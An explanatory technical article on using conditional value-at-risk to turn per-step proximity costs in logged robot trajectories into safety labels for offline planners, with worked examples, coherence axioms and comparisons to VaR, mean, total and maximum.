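# Conditional value-at-risk as a measure of trajectory safety: scoring and labelling offline data

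## What is a safety score for a trajectory, and who needs one?

A safety score for a trajectory is a number that measures how much risk a robot took during one recorded run. Engineers compute it after the run from a log of the robot's positions. One way is to assign a penalty at each moment for being close to an obstacle, then average the worst penalties. Statisticians call this kind of average the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR.

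Suppose a robot has to cross a room, and a table stands between it and its goal. A short route passes close to the corner of the table, while a longer one goes well around it. Neither ends in a collision, and a user may reasonably want either. *MoMo* (Syed, Parimi and Williams, 2026) describes a planner from MIT built around this choice and gives the example of a surgical robot. The robot may need to keep a wide clearance during a delicate phase of an operation, but a more direct movement is better when the patient needs rapid intervention.

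*Layered Risk Mapping for Autonomous Patient Transport in Expeditionary Medical Facilities* (2026) measures the trade-off between safety and efficiency in another medical setting, comparing ways of routing a robot that carries patients. At the lowest hazard density tested, routing without any risk information gave a mean clearance of 0.16 m from obstacles and a collision rate of 73.3%. The method with the widest clearance, 0.49 m, lowered the collision rate to 17.8% but also lowered the mean path efficiency score from 0.77 to 0.66. The efficiency scores vary a lot around their means, so the loss of efficiency is less certain than the gain in clearance.

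### Trajectories, policies and offline data

The log of one run is a *trajectory*, the sequence of states from start to end with a cost attached to each. A *state* describes the robot at one time step, for instance by its position and velocity. Four numbers are enough to describe a point moving across a floor, but the simulated four-legged robot in the tests by Syed and colleagues needs 29.

A *policy* is the rule a robot uses to choose its next action. The rule may involve chance, so *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a probability distribution over actions, given the state. A *planner*, as the term is used here, takes a start and a goal and returns a short list of intermediate states, or waypoints. A policy then steers the robot from each waypoint to the next.

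An *offline dataset* is a fixed collection of trajectories gathered beforehand. The learning algorithm trains on this collection and cannot run new trials. Levine and colleagues note that the policy behind the data may be unknown, and that learning this way is most appealing where trials are expensive or dangerous, as they often are with robots.

Trajectories need a safety score when a planner learns only from old logs. Such a planner can't try a bolder route and observe the result, so it has to find its examples of caution and boldness in the logs, which aren't sorted that way. One of the collections that Syed and colleagues use has more than 16,000 trajectories, far too many to grade by hand.

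### The proximity cost

The score starts from a *per-step cost*, written δ, which is a non-negative number charged at one time step. Where the danger is an obstacle, the natural choice is a proximity cost, which grows as the robot gets nearer. Its usual linear form is

δ = max(0, 1 − d/θ)

where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle and θ is the *influence radius*, the distance beyond which the cost is zero. At contact the cost reaches 1.

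For example, if the influence radius is 2 m, a robot 3 m from the nearest obstacle receives no penalty. The penalty is 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25 at 1.5 m and 0.75 at 0.5 m.

The linear cost is a convention, and other researchers use different curves. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, squares the same expression, with a safety margin of 8 cm in place of θ. *HALO* (2025), a method for learning navigation rewards from human preferences, includes an exponential penalty in the hand-made reward for its comparison methods. In the illustration above, the linear cost at 0.5 m is three times the cost at 1.5 m, and squaring makes it nine times. The influence radius matters just as much, since with θ = 1 m the step at 1.5 m would have zero cost. Two scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same cost function.

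The cost also doesn't have to concern obstacles. For a simulated drone that circles a safe central column, Syed and colleagues use a cost that rises with distance from the column, so the danger is straying too far. The later steps require only a non-negative number for every time step.

### Why closeness counts when the robot hits nothing

Penalising a robot for passing close to an obstacle, even when it does no harm, helps separate safer runs from riskier ones. The simplest alternative is a collision flag, 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise, which gives the same zero to a run that cleared the table by a centimetre and one that cleared it by a metre. In a dataset with few collisions, almost every trajectory would get the same score, and the two routes across the room would be indistinguishable.

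Hao shows the effect of the same flatness on a robot in training. In simulation, a robot arm learned to reach goals while avoiding two pillars that it could not observe and learned about only through the reward. When the reward penalised collisions alone, the arm passed close to the pillars, with a minimum clearance of 9.6 mm. Adding a proximity term raised the minimum clearance to 47.9 mm and made the path about 19% longer. Making the collision penalty 25 to 50 times as large instead produced a margin in only one or two of ten training runs.

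Hao then made the pillars thicker than in training, increasing their radius from 30 mm to as much as 55 mm. The policies trained with the proximity term still reached the goal without collision in more than 88% of attempts across the whole range, while those trained without it fell below 10% at the largest radius. The extra clearance left room for error about the pillars' size, though it had no apparent benefit when they were the expected size. This is a good reason to treat a near miss as riskier than a wide pass, even when neither causes damage. The evidence comes from one simulated task and concerns a training reward, not a label on old data. The point about flatness still applies to labels, since a cost that is constant everywhere outside the obstacle cannot rank two runs that both stayed outside.

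Some researchers use a cost that is zero everywhere outside the obstacle. Hakobyan and Yang (2020), in *Learning-Based Distributionally Robust Motion Control with Gaussian Processes*, measure "loss of safety" as how far a robot has intruded into the space an obstacle occupies. Their obstacles move, and the controller uses a spread of predicted positions for each one. A robot near an obstacle overlaps with some of those positions, so the probability of overlap reflects how close the robot is. A log of a finished run contains only the obstacle's actual positions, so this measure would be zero throughout a run without collisions.

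### What distance leaves out

Distance is still a rough measure of danger, most obviously because it leaves out speed. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (Bae, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares a robot's path with two variations, one that passes closer to the obstacle at the same speed and one that follows the same path at twice the speed. Both can be less safe than the original, but only the closer pass reduces the clearance. In a log sampled at fixed intervals, doubling the speed beside the table even lowers the total proximity cost, because the robot is recorded there for half as many steps, each with the same cost as before.

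Bae and colleagues correct for this by dividing speed by distance. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s at a distance of 0.5 m has a value of 1 per second. Either halving the distance or doubling the speed raises the value to 2 per second.

A second omission is the severity of a collision, which depends on what the robot would hit and how hard. Bae and colleagues contrast a robot passing a baby with one passing a trash bin. The routes can be identical and collision-free, but the robot should move more slowly and keep further away when passing the baby. What the robot is carrying matters too. In *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026), a robot arm carrying a cup of water has a geometrically valid route past a laptop but could spill the water. A cost based on distance alone would be the same if the cup were empty.

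Another measure of safety is the probability of a collision, which a recorded distance does not provide. Half a metre of clearance is safer beside a wall than beside a dog, because the dog may move. *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (2025) estimates this probability by computing how much of the distribution over each pedestrian's future position falls within a circle around the robot's planned position.

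Engineers usually use "risk" to mean a combination of likelihood and severity. *DRIVE Through the Unpredictability* (2025), for example, rates a fast off-road vehicle as at critical risk if its motion is hard to predict, but at moderate risk if its motion is predictable, since a collision is then improbable. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) calculates the probability of a collision and the risk separately, and includes kinetic energy in the risk, so that a head-on crash ranks highest. Computing the risk took at most about 8 microseconds longer than computing the probability alone. For old logs, the harder part is likely to be getting the inputs, such as what each obstacle was and how it might have moved.

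Proximity cost is best understood as a measure of exposure. It is a sensible proxy in a room where the obstacles are stationary and similar and the robot moves at a fairly steady speed, but a weak one in a kitchen with a toddler. Users who need a finer measure can replace δ with a cost that includes speed or the type of obstacle, without changing the rest of the procedure.

### Two meanings of "safety preference"

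The phrase "safety preference" has two meanings in this literature that are easy to confuse. It can mean how much risk a person accepts in return for efficiency, or a judgement that one of two trajectories is safer. For example, a user in a hurry can judge that the wide route across the room is safer and still ask for the short one.

Tolerance varies between people, and Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PATH*, measured some of that variation. They asked 15 people to drive a ground vehicle by remote control over a hillside near Beijing, between fixed start and goal points. The terrain offered longer routes on gentle slopes and more direct ones on slopes of 15 to 30 degrees. A five-item questionnaire, filled in beforehand, sorted the drivers into four aggressive, six neutral and five conservative. Meng and colleagues then built a system that recommends a route and a speed and adjusts both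 through one parameter:

| Setting | Minimum clearance | Average recommended speed |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.18 m | 1.07 m/s |
| Neutral | 0.35 m | 0.68 m/s |
| Conservative | 0.62 m | 0.43 m/s |

The figures come from test drives by three people, one from each group, so they are better evidence that the parameter works than of how drivers in general behave. Tolerance for risk also depends on the situation. *DRIVE Through the Unpredictability* notes that researchers testing a controller will accept critical risk if proper safety measures are in place, whereas a robotaxi company has little room for risk when dealing with the public.

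Judgements about the safety of trajectories can be recorded as comparisons or ratings. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) train on pairs of short clips labelled only by which clip is safer, "an ordering rather than a magnitude". For *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025), 14 people rated the riskiness of robot trajectories from 16 experiments. Neither comparisons nor ratings show how much risk the person giving them would accept.

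Syed and colleagues use the phrase to mean tolerance, as this report does from here on. They attach a "preference label" to each recorded trajectory, which can be confusing because no person expressed a preference about it. The label is a calculated guess at the tolerance for which that trajectory would have been a suitable answer.

### Why a whole run becomes one number

The planner that Syed and colleagues built takes a start, a goal and a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means the most caution. (For Meng and colleagues' parameter, higher values mean more caution.) The planner learns what the number means from examples, so each example needs a value on the same scale. A log instead has a cost for each time step, and runs differ in length, so these lists of costs have no natural order. One run may pass very close to an obstacle for a second, while another stays moderately close for a minute.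 Comparing them on one scale requires a rule that turns a list of costs into a single number, and the choice of rule determines which run counts as riskier.

Labelling single steps would avoid that choice, but the planner needs labels that separate cautious runs from bold ones, and that difference shows only over a whole run. Both routes across the room begin on open floor, where the cost is zero. A step from that stretch looks the same whether the robot is about to graze the table or go around it.

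The dial also depends on an assumption by Syed and colleagues that their datasets contain no trajectories that take extra risk without a matching gain in efficiency. If that assumption were false, a trajectory in which a robot wandered along the edge of the table and still arrived late would count as an example of high risk tolerance, and a user who asked for a quick route might get a similar one.

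Whichever rule is used, the score describes what happened in one recorded run. Levine and colleagues describe a policy and its surroundings as together producing a distribution of possible trajectories, and a log is one draw from it. The data also don't show what would have happened if the robot had acted differently, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives as a reason why learning offline is harder than learning by trial and error. In the illustration above, a robot that passed half a metre from a sleeping dog gets a cost of 0.75 whether or not the dog was about to wake up.

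## How does CVaR turn per-step costs into one number?

CVaR turns a list of costs into one number by averaging only the highest ones. The measure comes from finance, where a manager wants one figure for how large an investment's losses would be in the bad cases. In *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) gave a practical way to calculate it and to choose investments that keep it low.

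Syed and colleagues apply the same calculation to a trajectory by treating the cost of each time step as a possible loss. Each of the T steps has a weight of 1/T. "The worst 10%" therefore refers to the tenth of the recorded steps with the highest costs, whereas for an investment it refers to outcomes that have a 10% chance of happening.

### The threshold and the tail

The calculation has one setting, the level α, which is the share of steps left out of the average. At α = 0.9, the mildest 90% of steps drop out and the worst 10% remain. The procedure is:

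1. Sort the costs from lowest to highest.
2. Find the α-quantile, which is the smallest cost c such that at least a share α of the steps cost c or less. In a 100-step run at α = 0.9, this is the 90th cost in the sorted list.
3. Average the worst 1 − α share of the steps, in this case the ten highest costs.

The quantile, also called the *value-at-risk* (VaR), marks where the tail begins. The average in the last step is the CVaR. It is never lower than the VaR, because every cost in the tail is at least as high as the VaR.

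VaR alone would be a poor safety score because it doesn't reflect how high the costs go beyond the threshold. Suppose the 90th-lowest cost in a 100-step run is 0.3. The VaR is 0.3 whether the ten steps above it cost 0.35 each or 0.95 each, although in the second case the robot nearly touched something. The CVaR is 0.35 in the first case and 0.95 in the second. VaR also doesn't satisfy all the properties that define coherence, which the next section explains.

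The worst share doesn't always come to a whole number of steps. A 25-step run at α = 0.9 has a tail of 2.5 steps, so the third-highest cost counts at half weight. If the three highest costs are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the CVaR is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4)/2.5 = 0.64. Rounding the tail to two steps would give 0.70, and to three steps, 0.60. Rounding matters mostly for short runs.

### Three runs with the same total cost

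A made-up example shows what the procedure picks up. Trajectories A, B and C each have 100 steps and a total cost of 12, so each has a mean cost of 0.12. They differ in how the cost is spread over the run:

| Trajectory | Steps with a cost (all others are zero) | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.9 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 steps at 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.400 | 0.4 |
| B | 15 steps at 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.800 | 0.8 |
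| C | 1 step at 0.9 and 30 steps at 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.423 | 0.9 |

With the linear proximity cost and an influence radius of 2 m, a cost of 0.4 means the robot is 1.2 m from the nearest obstacle, and a cost of 0.8 means it is 0.4 m away. The robot therefore spent a long time at a moderate distance in A, and half as long but much closer in B. In C it came within 0.2 m for a single step and otherwise stayed slightly further away than in A.

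The ten worst steps of A all cost 0.4, so its CVaR is 0.4. Likewise, the CVaR of B is 0.8. The tail of C contains the single step at 0.9 and nine of the thirty steps at 0.37, so its CVaR is (0.9 + 9 × 0.37)/10 = 4.23/10 = 0.423.

By this score, B is by far the riskiest run and C is only slightly riskier than A. Ranking by the maximum would put C first because of one step. CVaR includes that step, but only as a tenth of the tail. Whether that is the right weight depends on what the step was, since a single reading could be a sensor error or the moment when the robot almost hit someone.

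Syed and colleagues use the CVaR as a raw score, then rescale it into a label between 0 and 1. Their formula averages every step at or above the threshold, while the figures here average exactly the worst 10% of steps. Their formula can therefore give a lower number when several steps tie at the threshold, as they do in C.

### Three ways to write CVaR

CVaR has several equivalent definitions, and papers switch between them. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) proves that three of them agree for any loss distribution with a finite mean, including the discrete distribution given by a finite list of costs. It also shows that CVaR is the same quantity as *expected shortfall*, a term common in banking.

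**The average of the worst share** is the definition behind the procedure above. It is the easiest definition to explain, and it suits scoring a log because it needs only a sort and an average. Software often describes CVaR this way too. For example, the Python optimisation library CVXPY defines its CVaR function as the average of the largest values that make up a given fraction of a list.

Acerbi and Tasche give another reason to prefer this form when the data are a sample from a larger population. Take a cost that is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. As the sample grows, its 90% quantile keeps flipping between 0 and 1, depending on whether slightly more or slightly less than a tenth of the draws are 1, while the average of the worst tenth converges to 1. Their proof assumes independent draws, but a robot's consecutive steps are not independent. This doesn't matter when describing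 one finished run, because the log contains every step being scored.

**The integral of the quantiles above α.** The same number can be written as

CVaR = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from α to 1,

where q(u) is the u-quantile of the costs. For a log, q(u) is a staircase made from the sorted costs, in which each step of the run has a width of 1/T. In C the staircase is at 0 up to u = 0.69, at 0.37 up to u = 0.99, and at 0.9 for the last hundredth. The area under it between 0.9 and 1 is 0.09 × 0.37 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0423, and dividing by 0.1 gives 0.423 again.

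This form is most useful for seeing how the score responds to the level α. Because CVaR is an area, a small change in α changes it only a little, whereas VaR can jump. In B, the 85th cost in the sorted list is 0 and the 86th is 0.8, so moving α from 0.85 to 0.86 takes VaR from 0 to 0.8, while CVaR is 0.8 at both levels. At α = 0.84, where one zero-cost step enters the tail, CVaR is still 0.75. The second decimal of α therefore matters fairly little when scoring a dataset with CVaR, but it can matter a lot with VaR.

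**The minimum over a trial threshold.** The form that made CVaR popular comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev:

CVaR = min over y of { y + E[(δ − y)⁺]/(1 − α) }

Here y is a guess at the threshold, (δ − y)⁺ is the amount by which a cost exceeds y (zero if it doesn't), and E is the average over all steps. When y equals the threshold, the expression is y plus the average excess within the tail, which is the average cost in the tail.

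The right guess for y also gives the lowest value. Raising y by a small amount increases the first term by that amount. It also reduces the excess of every step that costs more than y, so the second term falls by the same amount multiplied by the share of such steps and divided by 1 − α. Raising y therefore lowers the value when more than 10% of the steps cost more than y, and increases it when fewer than 10% do, so the minimum is at the threshold.

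For C at α = 0.9, the minimum is at y = 0.37. Only one step exceeds this, by 0.53, so the average excess over all 100 steps is 0.0053. Dividing by 1 − α = 0.1 gives 0.053, and adding y gives 0.423, as before. A wrong guess for y can only overstate the CVaR. For example, y = 0.3 gives 0.57 and y = 0.5 gives 0.54.

Rockafellar and Uryasev initially assumed a loss distribution without jumps, in which no single value has positive probability. That assumption fails for a log, where every recorded cost has a probability of at least 1/T. Their 2002 paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to distributions with jumps, which they consider especially important in practice because so many models rely on scenarios and finite samples.

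### Why the minimum form matters for optimisation

Sorting the costs is simpler than using the minimum form when scoring a finished log. The minimum form is more useful for choosing actions that make the CVaR low. Averaging the worst share directly is awkward there because each new choice changes the costs, and therefore the threshold and the set of steps in the tail.

The minimum form avoids the problem by treating y as one more quantity to choose, so an optimiser can search over the decision and y together without working out the threshold first. Rockafellar and Uryasev illustrated this with a portfolio of the S&P 500, long-term US government bonds and small-company stocks. They drew random samples of the returns and replaced each excess with an extra variable that had to be at least zero and at least the loss minus y. This made the problem a linear program, which existing software can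 solve efficiently even when it is large.

Xia and Glynn (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion*, use the same device for decisions made over time. They look for a policy that keeps the CVaR of the cost at individual steps low in the long run. Their setting is close to a robot's log because they use the costs of individual steps instead of the total cost of a run. Standard methods for finding policies add up or average a cost that depends only on the current state and action. CVaR doesn't fit this form, because whether a step belongs to the tail depends on the threshold, and the threshold depends on everything else the policy does.

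Fixing the threshold y removes the difficulty because each step then has an ordinary cost, y + (c − y)⁺/(1 − α), where c is the step's original cost, and a standard method can find the policy with the lowest average. Xia and Glynn show that the best y can be found by trying only the values that the original cost can take, so there are at most as many problems to solve as state–action pairs. That is still a lot of computation for a large system, so they also develop a faster method that alternates between improving the policy and improving y, though it may stop at a policy that is only locally optimal.

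Syed and colleagues' planner uses the CVaR score only to describe old trajectories and does not minimise it in this way, so the simplest form is enough.

### What the level α does

The level sets how much of a run the score takes into account. The scores of A, B and C at several levels are:

| Level α | Steps averaged | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all 100 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 0.5 | worst 50 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
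| 0.8 | worst 20 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.397 |
| 0.9 | worst 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.423 |
| 0.95 | worst 5 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.476 |
| 0.99 | worst 1 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.900 |

At α = 0, the score is the mean cost of all the steps. Raising α removes the lowest-cost steps from the average, so the score never falls as α rises. As α approaches 1, the score approaches the maximum per-step cost. In a 100-step run, it reaches that maximum at α = 0.99, when only one step is left.

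For example, the tail of C at α = 0.95 has five steps, one with a cost of 0.9 and four with a cost of 0.37, and their average is (0.9 + 4 × 0.37)/5 = 0.476. The highest-cost step makes up a fifth of this tail, compared with a tenth at α = 0.9, so its extra 0.53 above the other steps adds 0.106 to the score instead of 0.053.

The choice of level can also change which run counts as riskier. A scores slightly higher than C at α = 0.8 and slightly lower at 0.9, and the order switches at about 0.82. C scores higher than B only above about 0.988, where the tail is little more than one step long and the comparison depends almost entirely on a single measurement.

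If α is too low, CVaR ranks runs just as the mean does. At α = 0.5, the three runs have the same score because the worst 50 steps include every step with a nonzero cost. The score is then the total cost divided by 50, which is twice the mean. For runs of any length, CVaR is a fixed multiple of the mean whenever the share of zero-cost steps is at least α. In a dataset where robots typically spend 80% of their time in open space, a level of 0.7 would give little information beyond the mean.

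Rockafellar and Uryasev list 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the levels in common use in finance. Those are reasonable starting points for trajectories, but at 0.99 the score averages only a step or two unless the runs are long. One useful way to choose a level is to decide how long a close approach must last to dominate the score. With ten steps per second and runs of about 30 seconds, α = 0.9 averages the worst 3 seconds and α = 0.99 the worst 0.3 seconds. Scores within a dataset are comparable only if they all use the same level.

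### Two conventions for the same tail

Papers disagree about what α stands for. Some use it for the share left out of the tail, as here, and others for the tail itself, so the worst 10% can appear as either α = 0.9 or α = 0.1. The Greek letters vary as well:

| Source | The worst 10% | Symbol for the trial threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Syed and colleagues | α = 0.9 | none |
| Xia and Glynn | α = 0.9 | y |
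| Rockafellar and Uryasev | β = 0.9 | α |
| CVXPY | β = 0.9 | α |
| Acerbi and Tasche | α = 0.1 | s |

Rockafellar and Uryasev's notation is the easiest to misread, because their α is a cost, not a share. Acerbi and Tasche describe profits, with losses as low values, so anyone applying their formulas to per-step costs has to reverse the sign of the costs first.

Mixing up the conventions produces no error message. If a function takes the share of steps to leave out, entering 0.1 makes it average the worst 90% of the steps, and A, B and C all score 12/90 = 0.133. A quick test is to score a list of ten costs in which one is 1 and the rest are 0. The worst 10% should average 1, and a result of 0.111 means the function averaged the worst 90%.

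## Why measure the tail instead of the mean, the total or the maximum?

Syed and colleagues score the tail because much of a robot's log gives little evidence of how cautious the robot was. Cautious and bold robots both cross open floor, where the cost is zero, whenever an efficient route leads through safe space. These stretches dilute the difference between the two runs in an average over all steps, but an average over the worst 10% of steps excludes most of them.

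Dilution is a problem only when it affects some runs more than others. If all the runs in a dataset had the same share of open floor, their means would shrink by the same factor, and rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1 would undo it. But suppose a cautious run has 100 steps, of which 30 have a cost of 0.2, and a bold run has 400 steps, of which 30 have a cost of 0.8. With an influence radius of 2 m, these costs mean that the cautious robot stayed 1.6 m from the table and the bold one came within 0.4 m. Both runs have a mean cost of 0.06, so they would get the same label.

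At α = 0.9, the CVaR is 0.2 for the cautious run and 0.6 for the bold one. The bold run would have scored 0.8 with less open floor, but its tail includes some zero-cost steps. The next section examines this problem.

Syed and colleagues did not compare CVaR labels with labels based on any other summary of the same costs, so their case for measuring the tail depends on the dilution argument. That argument rules out fewer alternatives than it may seem to.

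### What each summary leaves out

The argument doesn't apply to the total, because extra zero-cost steps don't change it. In the example above, the totals are 6 for the cautious run and 24 for the bold one, so the total separates them well.

The total has a different weakness, because a long stretch at a moderate distance can outweigh a short, close pass. Suppose a robot takes the long way around the table and spends 80 steps 1.7 m away, at a cost of 0.15 per step, for a total of 12. A robot that cuts the corner and spends 12 steps at a cost of 0.8 has a total of only 9.6, so the total ranks the detour as the riskier run.

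The total is sometimes the right measure. If each step near an obstacle carries a small chance of an accident, proportional to that step's cost, the total cost is roughly proportional to the chance of an accident during the whole run. Research on safe reinforcement learning usually limits a sum of this kind. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard problem as earning the most reward while keeping the expected total cost within a budget, with later costs counting for less. The total suits a user who cares about accumulated exposure, while CVaR is better for one who cares about how close the robot came to an obstacle, which is nearer to what Syed and colleagues' users adjust.

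The table compares six summaries, using the three runs from the previous section:

| Summary | Main weakness as a safety score | Riskiest of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Falls when a run includes more open floor | Tie |
| Total | Can rank a long, distant pass above a short, close one | Tie |
| Share of steps costing more than 0.5 | Leaves out how far the costs exceed 0.5 | B |
| VaR at 0.9 | Leaves out how far the costs exceed the VaR | B |
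| Maximum | Leaves out how long the robot stayed close | C |
| CVaR at 0.9 | Leaves out everything below the tail | B |

The share of steps above a threshold depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.5, B has the largest share of the three runs, but at 0.35 it has the smallest. VaR does the reverse, fixing the share and giving the threshold, so the VaR at 0.9 is at most 0.5 exactly when no more than 10% of the steps have a cost above 0.5. VaR also places C below A, because C's one very close approach lies beyond the threshold and doesn't affect the VaR.

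The maximum depends on a single step, so one sensor error can decide the score of a whole run.

### Coherence, and why VaR lacks it

A more formal case for CVaR comes from finance. In the late 1990s, financial mathematicians proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and they called a measure with all four *coherent*. If Z and Z′ are uncertain costs and ρ is the risk measure, the properties are:

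- **Monotonicity:** if Z is never higher than Z′, whatever happens, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′).
- **Translation invariance:** adding a certain cost c raises the risk by exactly c, so ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c.
- **Positive homogeneity:** multiplying every cost by a factor b ≥ 0 multiplies the risk by b, so ρ(bZ) = bρ(Z).
- **Subadditivity:** the risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks, so ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′).

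In finance, subadditivity means that the measured risk of a portfolio is never greater than the sum of the risks of its separate investments. Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR has all four properties, even when the losses take only a few distinct values.

VaR is not subadditive. Acerbi and Tasche show this with an example that they liken to two risky bonds that never default together. Suppose that each bond has a 6% chance of default and would then lose its whole value of 100. At α = 0.9, the VaR of each bond is 0, because the chance of losing nothing is 94%, which is above 90%. An investor who holds both has a 12% chance of losing 100, so the VaR of the pair is 100. The CVaR is 60 for each bond and 100 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 120.

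VaR also ignores how bad the tail is, which can lead to absurd choices. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives an example with two options. The first costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The second costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. If the tail is the worst 30%, the VaR is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second. A robot that minimised VaR would therefore accept a 20% chance of a ten billion cost to lower its VaR by 0.01.

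Regulators have acted on these criticisms. Majumdar and Pavone note that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its market risk guidelines.

### Six axioms for robots

Majumdar and Pavone argue that robots should assess risk by similar rules. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and demands a deposit from the owner, large enough to convince it that the owner can pay for whatever the robot might do. The risk of operating the robot is the size of the deposit, and the axioms are conditions for setting that size sensibly. This requires costs to be expressed in money, which they assume from the start.

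Their first four axioms are the coherence properties. Subadditivity, for instance, means that the deposit for two robots working together should be no more than the sum of their separate deposits, since one may make up for the other's failure. They add two more:

- **Comonotone additivity:** if two costs always rise and fall together, the risk of the sum equals the sum of the risks, because neither cost offsets the other.
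- **Law invariance:** two costs with the same probability distribution have the same risk, whichever events produce them.

The mean plus the variance is a popular measure that fails. In another of their examples, a robot can run one of two controllers under four equally likely conditions. The first controller costs 1, 2, 3 and 4 in those conditions, and the second costs 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first costs less in one condition and the same in the others, but its costs are more spread out. Its mean plus variance is 3.75, compared with 3.44 for the second, so a robot using this measure would choose the second.

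CVaR satisfies all six axioms, but so do the mean and the maximum. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that a measure satisfies all six exactly when it is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. The axioms therefore support building a measure from CVaRs, but they don't determine the level α or rule out the mean and the maximum, which are the CVaRs at the two extreme levels.

Coherence is a reason to choose CVaR over VaR, but not over the mean. Engineers sometimes treat it as reason enough to use CVaR. *Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds* (Dong, Papalia and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses CVaR to plan routes for an off-road vehicle "because it is coherent". The paper's setting does match the one the axioms describe. Its model predicts a distribution of possible damage for each patch of ground and angle of approach. The planner takes the CVaR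 of that distribution at each step and adds the results over the route.

### What carries over to the steps of one run

Syed and colleagues instead apply CVaR to the steps of one finished run. The theorems still hold, since equally weighted steps behave mathematically like equally likely outcomes. The reasons for wanting the axioms are weaker here, because the steps all happened rather than being alternatives, and because money can't be set aside to cover a distance of half a metre.

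Monotonicity is the property that applies best to scoring runs. If one run's cost is at least as high as another's at every step, its score shouldn't be lower. This is a good reason to avoid the mean plus the variance, which could lower a run's score if the robot came closer to obstacles during its safest moments. Monotonicity doesn't help to choose between the six summaries in the table, because they all satisfy it for runs of equal length.

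Translation invariance matters little for labels. Adding 0.1 to the cost of every step in the dataset raises every CVaR by 0.1, and the rescaling to between 0 and 1 removes the change.

The rescaling also removes the effect of a change of units if the measure is positively homogeneous. The *entropic risk* measure, which is popular in control theory, isn't. It is the logarithm of the average of exp(λδ), divided by λ, where λ sets how strongly high costs dominate. With λ = 1, it ranks B as riskier than C when costs run from 0 to 1, but C as riskier when the same costs are rescaled to run from 0 to 100. A safety label shouldn't depend on the choice of units, so homogeneity is a practical advantage of CVaR.

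CVaR is subadditive, so when the costs from two obstacles are added, the CVaR of the total is never more than the sum of the separate CVaRs. VaR lacks this property. Suppose a robot passes a table during 6 steps of a 100-step run and a chair during 6 other steps, at a cost of 0.8 per step. At α = 0.9, the VaR is 0 for each obstacle alone and 0.8 for both. The CVaR is 0.48 for each alone and 0.8 for both. An engineer who scored the obstacles separately with VaR would conclude that neither pass mattered, whereas the separate CVaRs add up to 0.96, which is above the combined score. The sum is still an upper limit if the cost depends only on the nearest obstacle, since the larger of two non-negative costs can't exceed their sum.

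The financial motive for subadditivity doesn't carry over to robots, because passing a chair does nothing to offset the danger of passing a table. Majumdar and Pavone raise a similar doubt about their own axioms, using the example of a humanoid robot whose cost has one part for leaning over and another for looking away from a target. The robot can't do the two tasks separately, so it is unclear what their separate risks mean, and Majumdar and Pavone ask whether both axioms about adding costs should be dropped in such cases. Two obstacles can also be more dangerous together than apart, because a robot between a table and a wall has less room to correct an error. A score that adds up or compares distances won't reflect this unless the per-step cost includes it.

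Law invariance becomes a limitation when the outcomes are steps in a run, because their order can matter, whereas the order of random events is arbitrary. Ten steps close to an obstacle might be a single careful pass if they are consecutive, but if they are scattered over the run, they might mean that the robot kept drifting towards obstacles. CVaR and the other summaries in the table give both cases the same score.

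Coherence also offers protection when the assumed probabilities are wrong, but this benefit doesn't transfer to finished logs. The protection arises because any coherent measure equals the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR at α = 0.9, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than ten times as likely as first assumed. Each step in a finished log happened once, so the steps' weights aren't uncertain in this way.

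The axioms also don't cover joining two recordings end to end, which is common with logs. Suppose one 100-step run has a cost of 0.5 at every step, and another of the same length has a cost of 1 at 5 steps and zero at the rest. Both have a CVaR of 0.5 at α = 0.9, but joined into one 200-step run, they have a CVaR of 0.625. The score therefore depends partly on where a recording starts and stops.

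The proofs of coherence apply to the exact average of the worst 10%, but the formula printed by Syed and colleagues averages every step at or above the threshold. Acerbi and Tasche show that this version, the *tail conditional expectation*, is not subadditive in general. For the table and the chair, it gives 0.048 each and 0.8 together. It can also break monotonicity. C scores 0.387, but if 20 of its 30 steps at 0.37 fall to zero, the score rises to 0.418 even though the run has become safer. Both failures occur only when steps have tied values. Measured distances rarely tie, so the ties in a real log are mostly at zero.

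### Other measures of the tail

CVaR gives equal weight to every step in the tail and no weight to the rest. Two runs with the same worst 10% of steps get the same score, even if one robot spent the remaining 90% in open space and the other spent it fairly close to obstacles.

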